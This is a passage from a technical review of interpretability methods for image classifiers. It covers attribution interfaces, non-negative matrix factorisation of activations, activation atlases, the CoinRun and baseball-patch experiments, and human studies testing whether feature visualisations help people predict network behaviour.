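| Channel total | 3.8 | −0.3 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

The row totals give the attribution for each position. They resemble a saliency map, the usual display for attribution, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to a category. The article argues that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and that a saliency map covers only one category at a time. The article's interface calculates the attribution from every position of a hidden layer to all 1,000 categories, compresses each position's 1,000 numbers into a colour, and lays the colours over the activation grid. When the reader points at a cell, a legend lists the categories that the position supports most.

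Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest activation in each window, which fills the attribution maps with noise and checkerboard patterns. Olah and colleagues instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, so activations of 6 and 5 would get 6/11 and 5/11 of it. They also cancelled out the checkerboard patterns. The resulting maps are easier to read, but they no longer show the network's exact gradients.

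The column totals give attribution by channel, and the interface shows a picture of each important channel. The totals show that floppy ears contributed 3.8, but not where the ears were. Totals can also hide effects that cancel out. Fur supports the Labrador at A and counts against it at C, so its total is only −0.3 and it looks unimportant.

For attribution between layers, a neuron, position or channel in a later layer replaces the logit. The calculation is otherwise the same, but the result is in the later layer's arbitrary units. When the reader clicks on a channel, the interface shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels that it supports, which the activation grids don't show.

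### Labrador retriever or tiger cat

The article opens with an interface that compares two candidate categories for the puppy and kitten photograph. It works like this:

1. Run the photograph through InceptionV1 as far as mixed4d and record the activations of all 528 channels.
2. Calculate each channel's total attribution to the logit for "Labrador retriever" and to the logit for "tiger cat".
3. Subtract one from the other to get the channel's net evidence.
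4. Show the pictures of the channels with the most net evidence for each category.
5. When the reader points at a picture, lay a heatmap of that channel's activations over the photograph.

Suppose the floppy-ear channel has an attribution of 3.8 to the Labrador and −0.2 to the tiger cat. Its net evidence for the Labrador is the difference, 4. Net evidence is the right quantity for comparing two categories, as far as the linear estimate holds, because the difference between their logits determines which is more probable. A fur channel that adds 3 to both logits has no net evidence and is not displayed.

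The selection therefore depends on which two categories are compared. The announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a floppy ear that raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". In a comparison between those two breeds, the ear could disappear from the display even though it affects both scores.

The heatmap shows where the channel fired, but not how it affected the logit there. For the fur channel in the table above, the heatmap would be equally bright at A and C, although fur raised the Labrador logit at A and lowered it at C. A reader who took the bright areas as evidence for the Labrador would be wrong about C. A second map showing attributions would prevent this mistake.

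The interface's explanation of the classification is a hypothesis, which one could test by setting the floppy-ear channel to zero and running the rest of the network. If the Labrador logit fell by much less than 3.8, the explanation would have overstated the channel's effect. Even a correct explanation would cover only the channels shown. Olah and colleagues estimate that going through the many other channels with slight effects would take hours.

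### From 103,488 numbers to six groups

Adding up a layer's values by position or by channel mixes together everything along the other dimension. Matrix factorisation searches for combinations of positions and channels that summarise the layer better. Many neurons activate together, such as the ear, fur and snout neurons on a puppy's head, so a reader can often treat them as one unit.

The first step flattens the cube of activations into a table V with one row for each position and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller tables S and P that minimise

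‖V − SP‖², with no negative numbers in S or P.

Each row of P is a group's direction, the proportions in which its channels fire. Each column of S records how strongly the group is present at every position. Here is an invented example with four positions and three channels:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Dog snout | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
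| C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Group 1 has the direction (6, 3, 2), which corresponds to a furry ear, and group 2 has the direction (2, 3, 6), which corresponds to a furry snout. D contains one of each, so its vector is (6, 3, 2) + (2, 3, 6) = (8, 6, 8). The groups reproduce the table exactly in this example, but in a real layer they don't account for all of the activations.

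Because NMF bans negative numbers, groups can only add to one another. If negative numbers were allowed, the method could describe C as group 1 plus (−4, 0, 4), a direction meaning "less ear and more snout". That direction might help with compression, but it doesn't correspond to anything at C. The article reports that NMF needs more groups for the same accuracy, but its groups seem more independent and meaningful.

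In mixed4d, V has 196 rows and 528 columns, or 103,488 numbers. With six groups, S has 196 × 6 = 1,176 numbers and P has 6 × 528 = 3,168, for a total of 4,344, or about 4% of the original. Gradient ascent turns each of the six rows of P into an idealised image, just as it does for an activation vector. Each of the six columns of S becomes a coloured map over the photograph, so the reader can look at pictures rather than numbers.

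A group's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its share of each neuron. For the puppy and kitten, six groups in mixed4d have roughly these attributions, numbered from left to right by where in the photograph they are strongest:

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
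| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 supply most of the evidence for the Labrador, and groups 5 and 6 favour the cat. Group 4 raises both logits by about the same amount, so it hardly affects the choice between them.

Any grouping loses information, and using fewer groups loses more but makes the result easier to read. What is lost also depends on which values we factorise. Factorising the activations preserves what the network detected, factorising the gradients preserves what would change the output, and factorising the attributions preserves what contributed to the current output. The squared error depends on the arbitrary scale of each channel when we factorise activations, but not when we factorise attributions to a logit. For example, if we factorise activations and multiply the snout channel by 10, errors in that channel count 100 times as much and the groups may change.

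Olah and colleagues also tried to make the groups of an earlier layer combine naturally into those of a later one. They split each activation in the earlier layer among the later groups, in proportion to the absolute size of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups becomes 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Factorising the resulting larger table gives earlier groups that tend to affect particular later ones. They weren't confident that this was the best method.

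### Why the groups hold for one photograph only

NMF fits its directions to the 196 vectors of one photograph. Suppose another photograph contains a fur rug, which produces (0, 6, 0) in the invented layer. The best mixture of the two groups from the table is 0.22 of each, or about (1.8, 1.3, 1.8). The interface would show a faint ear and a faint snout on the rug, and the mixture would leave 78% of the vector's squared length unaccounted for.

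The article therefore calculates new groups for each photograph, so groups from different photographs can't be compared directly. Group 2 for the puppy has no particular relation to group 2 for a car, and a group that looks like an ear in two photographs may have different directions in each. NMF can also find directions shared by thousands of photographs if their rows are stacked into one table, though these directions will usually fit any one photograph less closely.

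### A grammar of interfaces

The article describes its displays as instances of a common structure, or grammar. An interface consists of elements, and each element shows some content in some style of presentation. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer has divided into atoms such as positions, channels, neurons or groups. Operations then filter the content or carry it over to another layer. In these terms, the comparison of the Labrador and the tiger cat looks like this:

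| Part of the grammar | Choice in this interface |
|---|---|
| Layers | mixed4d and the output |
| Atoms | The 528 channels, and two of the 1,000 categories |
| Content | Activations and attributions |
| Presentation | Idealised images and heatmaps |
| Operations | Filter by attribution, and show a heatmap when the reader points at a channel |

Changing one row gives a different interface. If groups replace channels as the atoms, the reader compares six pictures instead of a selection from 528. Replacing the idealised images with photographs leaves the attributions the same but gives the reader different evidence about what each channel detects.

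Designers can use the grammar as a checklist to find combinations that nobody has tried, but it doesn't predict which ones people will understand. Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative and say that a trustworthy interface shouldn't lead its users to false conclusions about the network, even when the information it shows is correct. The activation heatmap seems to me a good example of this risk.

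They also suggest extending the grammar beyond layers. If it included training photographs as atoms, an interface could show which photographs led the network to treat floppy ears as evidence for a Labrador. If it included the network's weights, people could act on what they find. For instance, someone could object to the reasons behind a classification, and training could then adjust the weights to change those reasons as well as the answer.

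The article warns that training a network to look right in the interface may make the interface misleading. Suppose reviewers object to a channel that has an attribution of 3. Training could remove the channel's influence, or spread it over 100 channels with attributions of 0.03 each. In the second case, the logit would be the same, but none of those channels would appear near the top of the display.

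### The interface in a video game

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the fullest later use of these ideas. It studied a network trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character has to avoid enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. The network receives one small image at a time, chooses an action and estimates its chance of success. The researchers used integrated gradients to attribute this estimate to a hidden layer.

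They changed two parts of the 2018 design. They factorised the attributions instead of the activations, using a few thousand frames, so that the same groups applied throughout the game. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before applying NMF. They also replaced the idealised images with patches from real frames, because optimisation produced only featureless clouds of colour. Stronger and weaker jitter, other objectives and retraining on more varied graphics didn't help. They suspect that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, which works within the game but makes the network respond unpredictably to other images.

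The interface helped explain particular mistakes. At one point, the estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% for a single frame, and the attributions showed that the network had mistaken its own crouching character for a saw.

Hilton and colleagues then tested their interpretation by changing the weights. For a group with direction v, they altered the next layer so that it ignored the part of each activation vector that lies along v. If they had identified the saw detector correctly, the character should run into saws more often but otherwise play as before. They tested each network on 10,000 levels:

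| Network | Failed on saws | Failed on enemies moving left | Failed on enemies moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw group removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy group removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is much better evidence than a plausible picture, because the groups made it possible to predict what would go wrong. But the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the interface had missed, because it failed much less often than the original network did when the researchers made the saws invisible. In that test, the original network failed on 32.2% of levels because of saws.

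The signs of some attributions were also puzzling. In one frame, the saw group counted for success at some positions and against it at neighbouring ones. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that credit can be divided oddly between features that usually appear together. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level, a network could add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. The total is 2% either way, but someone who saw the second split might conclude that walls are dangerous.

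It isn't clear how much the grouping contributed, because the groups' directions were close to single channels and NMF mostly picked out the channels that mattered. The approach also depended on training on varied levels. Two researchers rated 70% to 96% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4% to 53% in networks trained on 100. Hilton and colleagues regard these ratings as illustrative, since the raters could partly guess which network was which.

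### Shared groups and tests with people

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) extended the groups to explain whole categories. It applied NMF to a classifier's last grid of activation vectors, using all the training photographs of one category. After this grid, the network only averages over positions and applies one set of weights, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and a group's attribution is exact. For example, a group with an average strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the logit. Only the activations that the groups fail to reproduce remain unexplained.

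*CRAFT* (2022) takes random crops of photographs, averages each crop's activations over all positions, and applies NMF to the averages to find directions. For a new photograph, it keeps those directions fixed and calculates only how much of each is present. The same directions can therefore be used for more than one photograph, provided that the crops included the relevant features.

No controlled study appears to have tested the 2018 interfaces. Such a study would need to separate the effects of the building blocks, since a reader might benefit from the pictures but not from the attributions. *FaCT* (2025) used a design that would suit part of this. It showed the same learned concepts with and without attribution to the input, and no participant saw both versions of a concept.

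There is evidence about the groups, though with highlighted photographs in place of idealised images. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a photograph with one area highlighted and asked which of five groups it belonged to. Each group appeared as five photographs with the relevant areas highlighted. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The experiment compared NMF with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers:

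| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, which supports the impression given in the 2018 article that NMF's groups are more meaningful. Its advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Of the 157 people who completed the survey, Zhang and colleagues excluded those who scored below 20%, which somewhat inflates the percentages for all three methods.

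The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs, they were 78% confident with both NMF and PCA, but were right about twice as often with NMF. People may therefore like an interface without understanding it.

Matching a photograph to a group is also easier than working out what a classifier relies on. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 participants to judge which attributes a classifier used. They had trained it on generated images to distinguish two imaginary animals, built from blocks, that differ in leg position. Colour and block shape also correlated with the type of animal in the training images, so the classifier learned to use both.

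One set of participants saw groups produced by an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' method, again shown as highlighted example images. Another set saw only 50 images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's logit. The sorted images worked better than the groups.

Part of the explanation may be that these groups were poor. The classifier's activations could be negative, so Sixt and colleagues had to use a factorisation without the non-negative constraint. Even the five groups they selected had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the logit. But better groups still wouldn't let highlighting separate an animal's colour from the shape of its blocks. Both occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted leg doesn't show which of the two the classifier used. Idealised images might separate them, since optimisation can change the colour without changing the shape, but the study did not include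 any.

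## A map of one million activation vectors

The activation grid and its groups mostly cover one photograph at a time. To learn what else mixed4c detects, a reader would have to go through thousands of grids and remember what they had in common. Looking at pictures of the layer's 512 channels would be quicker, but channels seldom fire alone. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compare studying individual channels to studying English through its 26 letters, which make up every word but teach a learner far less about what the language can express than common words do.

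*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in March 2019, presents an activation atlas, which shows combinations of channels that occur in real photographs. The atlas builds on a 2014 display by Andrej Karpathy, who arranged photographs by their activations so that images the network treats as similar were close together. The atlas uses idealised images instead of photographs.

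### Making the atlas

1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1, and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use a projection method called UMAP to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map.
4. Average the vectors in each cell, channel by channel.
5. Optimise an idealised image for each average, using the score that multiplies the dot product by the cosine.
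6. Estimate each vector's attribution to all 1,000 logits, average these within the cell, and label the cell with the category it supports most.

A layer like mixed4c produces one vector at each of 196 positions in a photograph, so about 5,100 photographs would supply a million vectors. Taking only one vector from each photograph gives much more variety, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches of the image.

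UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) finds each vector's nearest neighbours among the full 512-number vectors and links them, with stronger links for closer neighbours. It then arranges the vectors as points on a plane, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Points close together on the map therefore usually represent similar vectors, but larger distances are a much less reliable guide to how different the vectors are.

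A flat map inevitably distorts some of the distances between vectors. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are all the same distance from one another, but at most three points on a flat page can be. If we put the four at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs are 1.41 times as far apart as the others, a difference that doesn't exist between the original vectors. The map's horizontal and vertical axes also don't correspond to anything in the network.

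### What an average can hide

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for floppy ears and one for car wheels. A cell containing the vectors (8, 0) and (0, 8) has an average of (4, 4), and so does a cell containing (4, 4) twice. Both cells therefore get the same picture, perhaps an ear blended with a wheel, even though no patch in the first cell produced a combination like (4, 4). Hamblin and colleagues found that there may even be combinations that no image can produce.

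An average can also hide a minority of the vectors. Nine copies of (8, 0) and one of (0, 8) average to (7.2, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with (8, 0). The picture will show an ear, and the reader can't tell from it that one of the ten vectors represented a wheel.

UMAP makes such mixtures less likely, since (8, 0) and (0, 8) share no active channels and should end up far apart. But the placement of the grid lines doesn't depend on where the clusters are, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a cell's average may not be close to any real cluster. One could check for mixing by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is 1 for the cell with two identical vectors and 0.71 for the ear and the wheel.

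The labels are also based on averages. If one patch in a cell adds 5 to the "streetcar" logit and 3 to "fireboat", and another adds 5 to "dock" and 3 to "fireboat", the averages are 2.5 for "streetcar", 2.5 for "dock" and 3 for "fireboat". The cell's label is then "fireboat", even though each patch supports another category more.

Carter and colleagues averaged the vectors within the cells of a grid, though clustering them first would be a more obvious way to keep unlike vectors apart. They tried k-means and two other clustering methods, but found the resulting images subjectively worse and harder to interpret. They also wanted a map that readers could zoom into, which is easier with a grid. It's understandable to prefer clearer images in a tool for browsing, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

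*TopoAct* (2019) instead clusters the vectors in the original space. It uses a method called mapper, which divides the vectors into overlapping batches, clusters each batch, and links clusters that share members. Each cluster in the resulting network can have its own averaged image. Drawing the network on a page still distorts distances, but the links reflect relations in the original space.

### What the maps showed

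The top left of the mixed4c atlas contains animal heads, mostly generic eyes, fur and noses rather than particular species. The images further down show fur and the backs of animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, and finally beaches and water. Other regions contain text, people and round fruit, sorted mostly by colour.

Many of the water cells have labels such as "starfish", "stingray" or "hippopotamus", although their pictures contain no animals. Each label names a category that the cell is evidence for, and photographs of these animals often contain water. Cells that show people similarly support "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball", since few ImageNet categories are specifically about people. The people in the pictures have a uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. Averaging might also contribute, because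 an average of different skin colours is a single colour.

Carter and colleagues traced several paths across the map along which the pictures change gradually, such as from a single person to a crowd or from sharp plants to blurry ones. They chose these paths after making the map, and they caution that a smooth path on the page may not be smooth in activation space. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studied learned features of the DINOv3 encoder using a change chosen in advance, which is a stronger design than looking for patterns in a finished map. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and found features that tracked the lighting consistently across the objects.

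Atlases of different layers show a progression from textures in mixed3b to parts of objects in mixed4c and nearly complete categories in mixed5b. They also suggest that the network combines features. In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate cells that both strongly support "sandbar", while in mixed5b they appear together in a single picture.

Carter and colleagues say the two ideas appear to be fused. The network may have learned a new feature for sandbars. Or mixed5b may still detect sand and water separately, but a single position now covers both because it draws on a wider patch of the photograph than a position in mixed4c does. For example, if the layer has one channel for sand and one for water, a position on the shoreline could produce (5, 5). The picture for that vector would contain both, even though no channel detects the combination. One could test for a new feature by looking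 for a channel or direction that responds to sandbars but hardly at all to sand or water alone.

The map's overall shape also changes from layer to layer. A vague mammal region in mixed4a separates into animals and people in mixed4b, and by mixed4e the map has many narrow "peninsulas" of specialised features. UMAP makes a new layout for each layer, so some of these changes may come from the projection.

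### Shark teeth and baseball stitching

An atlas can also be restricted to one category. In mixed4d, the regions that support "fireboat" contain windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so buildings and water are more useful for telling the two apart.

To compare two categories directly, Carter and colleagues set each picture's horizontal position by the difference between its attributions to the two categories, so the horizontal axis has a definite meaning, unlike in the full atlas. They set the vertical position with t-SNE, an older projection method. They kept every vector with a large attribution to either category, even if it supported a third category more, and the most surprising pictures came from vectors that did.

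In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic that most strongly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues suggested that the network uses the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a picture on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. The corresponding cell in mixed5b supported labels for various balls, most strongly "baseball".

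If the network uses the same detector for baseballs and sharks, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top category changed to "great white shark". When they used a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

Some invented logits show why the size matters:

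| Baseball | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Small | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Large | 12 | 16 | 21 |

Each increase in size adds 3 to the shark logit and 10 to the baseball logit. The shark logit passes the whale logit first because it starts much closer, but the baseball logit soon passes both.

A third example worked less well. The pictures on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan" included noodles, but pasting noodles onto a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score by less than the changes in the earlier examples lowered theirs. The noodle pictures were nearer the centre of the display, meaning their attributions to the two categories differed less, so a weaker effect was to be expected. The network also associates noodles with woks rather than mistaking them for something else. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs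 contained more noodles in woks than in frying pans.

They then tested ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the relevant original category. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about 2 in 5 photographs. When they chose the best of four corners and the best patch size for each photograph, the proportion rose to about 1 in 2. The lower figure is the better measure of a patch's reliability, because trying several placements and keeping the best can only raise the success rate.

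The experiment is stronger evidence than the pictures alone because its prediction could have failed. A viewer who sees both stitching and teeth in an optimised image may be imagining the resemblance, but the network's classification of a photograph of a whale with a baseball on it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The test also used ordinary photographs, so the result can't be dismissed as a peculiarity of optimised images.

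The patch experiment doesn't show how often an atlas leads to correct predictions. People chose the ten patches, and Carter and colleagues stress that many comparisons reveal no such patch and that some pictures have no effect when pasted. They tested only one network, on photographs from its own training set. They also note that adversarial patches, which an optimiser designs to fool a network, work far more reliably. The hand-chosen patches interested them because people had come up with them by studying the network.

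The result also doesn't prove that the network has one detector for both stitching and teeth. Carter and colleagues compared each patch with random noise to check that it wasn't working just by covering up evidence for the original category. A tennis ball or a red-and-white mug would have been a useful further control, since any distinct object might change the network's answer from whale to shark. Another useful test would be to remove the supposed shared direction from the activations and paste the baseball again. If the answer still changed to "great white shark", something other than that direction would have to be causing the effect.

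It's also unclear how much the pictures contributed, because a list of categories that share evidence might have been enough to find some of these patches. Someone who saw only the label "baseball" on a cell that supports "great white shark" could have thought of the same experiment. The label "steam locomotive" is a similar clue for the scuba diver.

### How much depends on the sample and the settings

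An atlas shows only what is in its sample, so if the network responds to something that no ImageNet photograph contains, that thing will be missing. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, but rare features can still get lost. Something that appears in one patch out of 100,000 would supply about ten vectors in a million, and these could disappear when they are averaged with the other vectors in their cells. Sampling a different dataset would give a different atlas, which could be useful for finding out what an unfamiliar dataset contains.

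UMAP and t-SNE can produce quite different layouts from the same vectors, and so can either method with different settings. Cell size is also somewhat arbitrary. With a million vectors, a 20 by 20 grid has an average of 2,500 vectors per cell, compared with 100 for a 100 by 100 grid. The finer grid hides fewer differences but requires 25 times as many pictures. Carter and colleagues handled this in some displays by making the cells smaller as the reader zooms in.

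Maps of different layers aren't aligned, so similar features appear in unrelated places and a reader can't follow a region from one layer to the next. Atlases of two slightly different networks are just as hard to compare. For this reason, Carter and colleagues thought atlases were inadequate for helping researchers improve their models.

The atlas also doesn't show how features combine. A vector for a dog on a beach might be roughly the sum of a dog vector and a beach vector, but the map gives it a single location, which can't be close to everything the vector resembles. Carter and colleagues thought matrix factorisation might help, but didn't know how to apply it.

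### Newer maps

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues applied most of the 2019 design to UNI, a transformer for microscope images of tissue. For each image, they recorded the vector of UNI's class token, which summarises the whole image, and they arranged these vectors with t-SNE. For each grid cell, they optimised an image whose activations matched the cell's average vector in length as well as direction. The atlas for nine types of colorectal tissue had a 10 by 10 grid, and those for cancers had 20 by 20 grids.

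The most important addition was a test with experts. Four pathologists labelled the cells independently, and Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also had the pathologists label real images and images optimised for a single category's logit. For the nine tissue types, the results were:

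| Images | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Real tissue | 0.75 |
| Atlas cells | 0.58 |
| Images optimised for one category | 0.31 |

Agreement on atlas cells was much higher for some cancers than for others. It was 0.82 in an atlas of sarcoma, lymphoma, melanoma and bowel cancer, 0.59 when the pathologists had to distinguish colon cancer from rectal cancer, and only 0.11 for eleven separate types of cancer.

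Gustav and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the tissues themselves, because the pathologists also agreed less about real images when the categories were more alike. This is plausible for colon and rectal cancer, but it doesn't explain why the pathologists agreed less about atlas cells than about real images when classifying the nine tissue types. That difference suggests that averaging or optimisation lost something. The pathologists could also agree on a wrong answer, and Gustav and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of consistency, not as evidence that the model works as the pictures suggest.

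In other recent maps, the points represent different things. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced SemanticLens in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Each point in their map is a channel, which they call a "neuron". To place a channel, they collect the 30 photographs that activate it most, crop them to the relevant parts, convert them to vectors with a version of CLIP, and average the vectors. They then use UMAP to produce the overview from these averages.

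Because CLIP also converts text to vectors, a user can search the map for "watermark" or "person". Every channel gets a vector in the same space, so SemanticLens can compare channels from different layers and even different networks, which the 2019 atlas couldn't do. The drawback is that closeness now depends on CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues point out that two channels for stripes can have similar vectors even though one helps the network recognise zebras and the other a striped fish.

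If half of a channel's top photographs show foxes and half show cars, their average again represents neither. SemanticLens checks for this by dividing the photographs into two clusters and measuring how much the clusters' averages differ.

Dreyer and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the baseball test. Their map showed that a ResNet50 classifier associated "ox" with palm trees, carts and Indian people, so they generated images containing these but no ox. When an image contained only one of the three, the classifier's "ox" logit was easy to distinguish from its logit for a real ox photograph. When an image contained all three, the classifier ranked "ox" among its top five categories more than half the time.

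Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, mapped 32,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from DINOv2. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of about eight of these directions. This partly restores what the atlas lost by giving each vector a single location. The dog on the beach can now be represented by one point in a dog region and another in a beach region.

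Fel and colleagues coloured the points by how much they contribute to three tasks: classifying images, dividing them into regions, and estimating depth. Classification used directions from all over the map, while the other two tasks used directions from more compact areas. The top 50 directions for dividing images into regions all responded along the edges of objects and formed a tight cluster. Because UMAP preserves only local structure, Fel and colleagues also calculated cosines in the original space and found that the 100 most important directions for each task were more alike than directions chosen at random.

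Directions that are close together aren't necessarily active together. The correlation between closeness and co-activation was only 0.28, and when Fel and colleagues drew lines between directions that often occur together, the lines crisscrossed the whole map. Some directions were near opposites, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, whose cosine is close to −1. A method that treats a low cosine as a sign of unrelated features would miss that these two are related.

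A map of learned directions may have no visible structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied UMAP to directions learned from two models of cell biology and got a shapeless cloud, because nearly all the directions were at right angles to one another. Linking directions that were active together gave a more useful layout.

Neither SemanticLens nor the DINOv2 map uses optimised images. Dreyer and colleagues chose photographs for SemanticLens because optimised images often differ too much from the network's training data. The interactive version of the DINOv2 map shows photographs with the active patches highlighted, but these can mislead too. For many categories, including rabbits, Fel and colleagues found a direction that is active everywhere except on the animal, but only if the animal is in the photograph. The highlighted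 patches show grass and sky, so a reader would probably think the direction detects background. The reader can discover the mistake only by removing the rabbit, which makes the response to the background disappear.

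## Experiments on whether people can use the images

The pathologists who labelled atlas cells could agree on a name without being able to predict what the network would do. A stricter test is whether an idealised image helps people predict the network's response to a photograph they haven't seen. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test for single channels of InceptionV1.

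### One trial

The participant sees two new photographs in the middle of a screen. One comes from the photographs that produce the highest average activation of a certain channel across all positions, and the other from those that produce the lowest. Nine reference images that activate the channel strongly appear on one side, and nine that activate it very little appear on the other. The participant chooses the new photograph they think activates the channel strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the right answer.

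Suppose the channel responds to striped fur. If the references are photographs, one side might show tigers and zebras and the other side plates and empty skies. The new photographs are a tabby cat and a teapot, and the right answer is the cat. If the references are idealised images, the participant sees nine pictures optimised to raise the channel's activation and nine optimised to lower it, but the two new pictures are still photographs.

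Someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time, which is 22 or 23 right answers out of 45. A score of 82% means 37 right answers.

### Idealised images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues first tested ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks, using 45 channels from all nine modules. They scored close to chance with no reference images, 82% with idealised images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

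A second experiment used 80 channels, including 20 from the first, and 23 people, 13 of them without expertise. In an appendix to their next paper, the researchers also repeated the comparison online with 260 people, half of whom saw each kind of image. These are the results with nine references on each side (the margins are two standard errors):

| Experiment | Participants | Idealised images | Photographs |
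|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Online | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Participants scored higher with photographs than with idealised images each time, by 10 to 19 percentage points. Scores for idealised images varied a good deal, perhaps because the channels and participants differed between experiments, so the 82% shouldn't be taken as typical. Experts did no better than other people in the second experiment. Choosing channels by hand for their clear pictures also made little difference, which is some reassurance about the hand-picked examples in the Distill articles.

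The results varied widely between channels, which the average doesn't show. For one channel in mixed4d, four of the ten participants were right with idealised images and nine with photographs. For one in mixed5b, it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that each kind of image sometimes shows something the other doesn't.

Idealised images also produced activations about ten times as strong as the photographs did. To test whether this difference was the problem, Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation when the activation reached the level of the photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features, so stopping early didn't solve the problem.

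Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to real images. That is a good reply if the question is which references are more useful, but it doesn't establish what the participants learned. If a channel responds to water and its top photographs all contain boats, someone who looks for a boat will often choose correctly but misunderstand what the channel responds to. The main advantage of optimisation is supposed to be that it avoids this mistake.

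### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Comments from reviewers and audiences led the same group to test this advantage directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They reasoned that people who know what causes a response should be able to predict how it changes when part of the photograph is hidden.

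The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each 224 by 224 pixels with a 90-pixel-wide square covered in a uniform colour. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered the activation least. The participant had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. For a channel that responds to water, for example, the whole photograph might give an activation of 10, the copy with the boat covered 9, and the copy with the water covered 3. A participant who thought the channel detected boats would wrongly choose the copy with the water covered.

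The experiment had five conditions with 50 online participants each. Every participant answered 18 questions, one per channel. The first group saw nine idealised images as references, the second saw nine photographs, the third saw a mixture of both, the fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important square, and the fifth saw no references.

| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
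|---|---|
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Idealised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixture or blurred photographs | 66 to 67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the less varied area | 63% |

People without reference images did better than chance because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Idealised images raised the average from about 11 right answers out of 18 to about 12, a statistically significant improvement. None of the differences between kinds of reference image were statistically significant.

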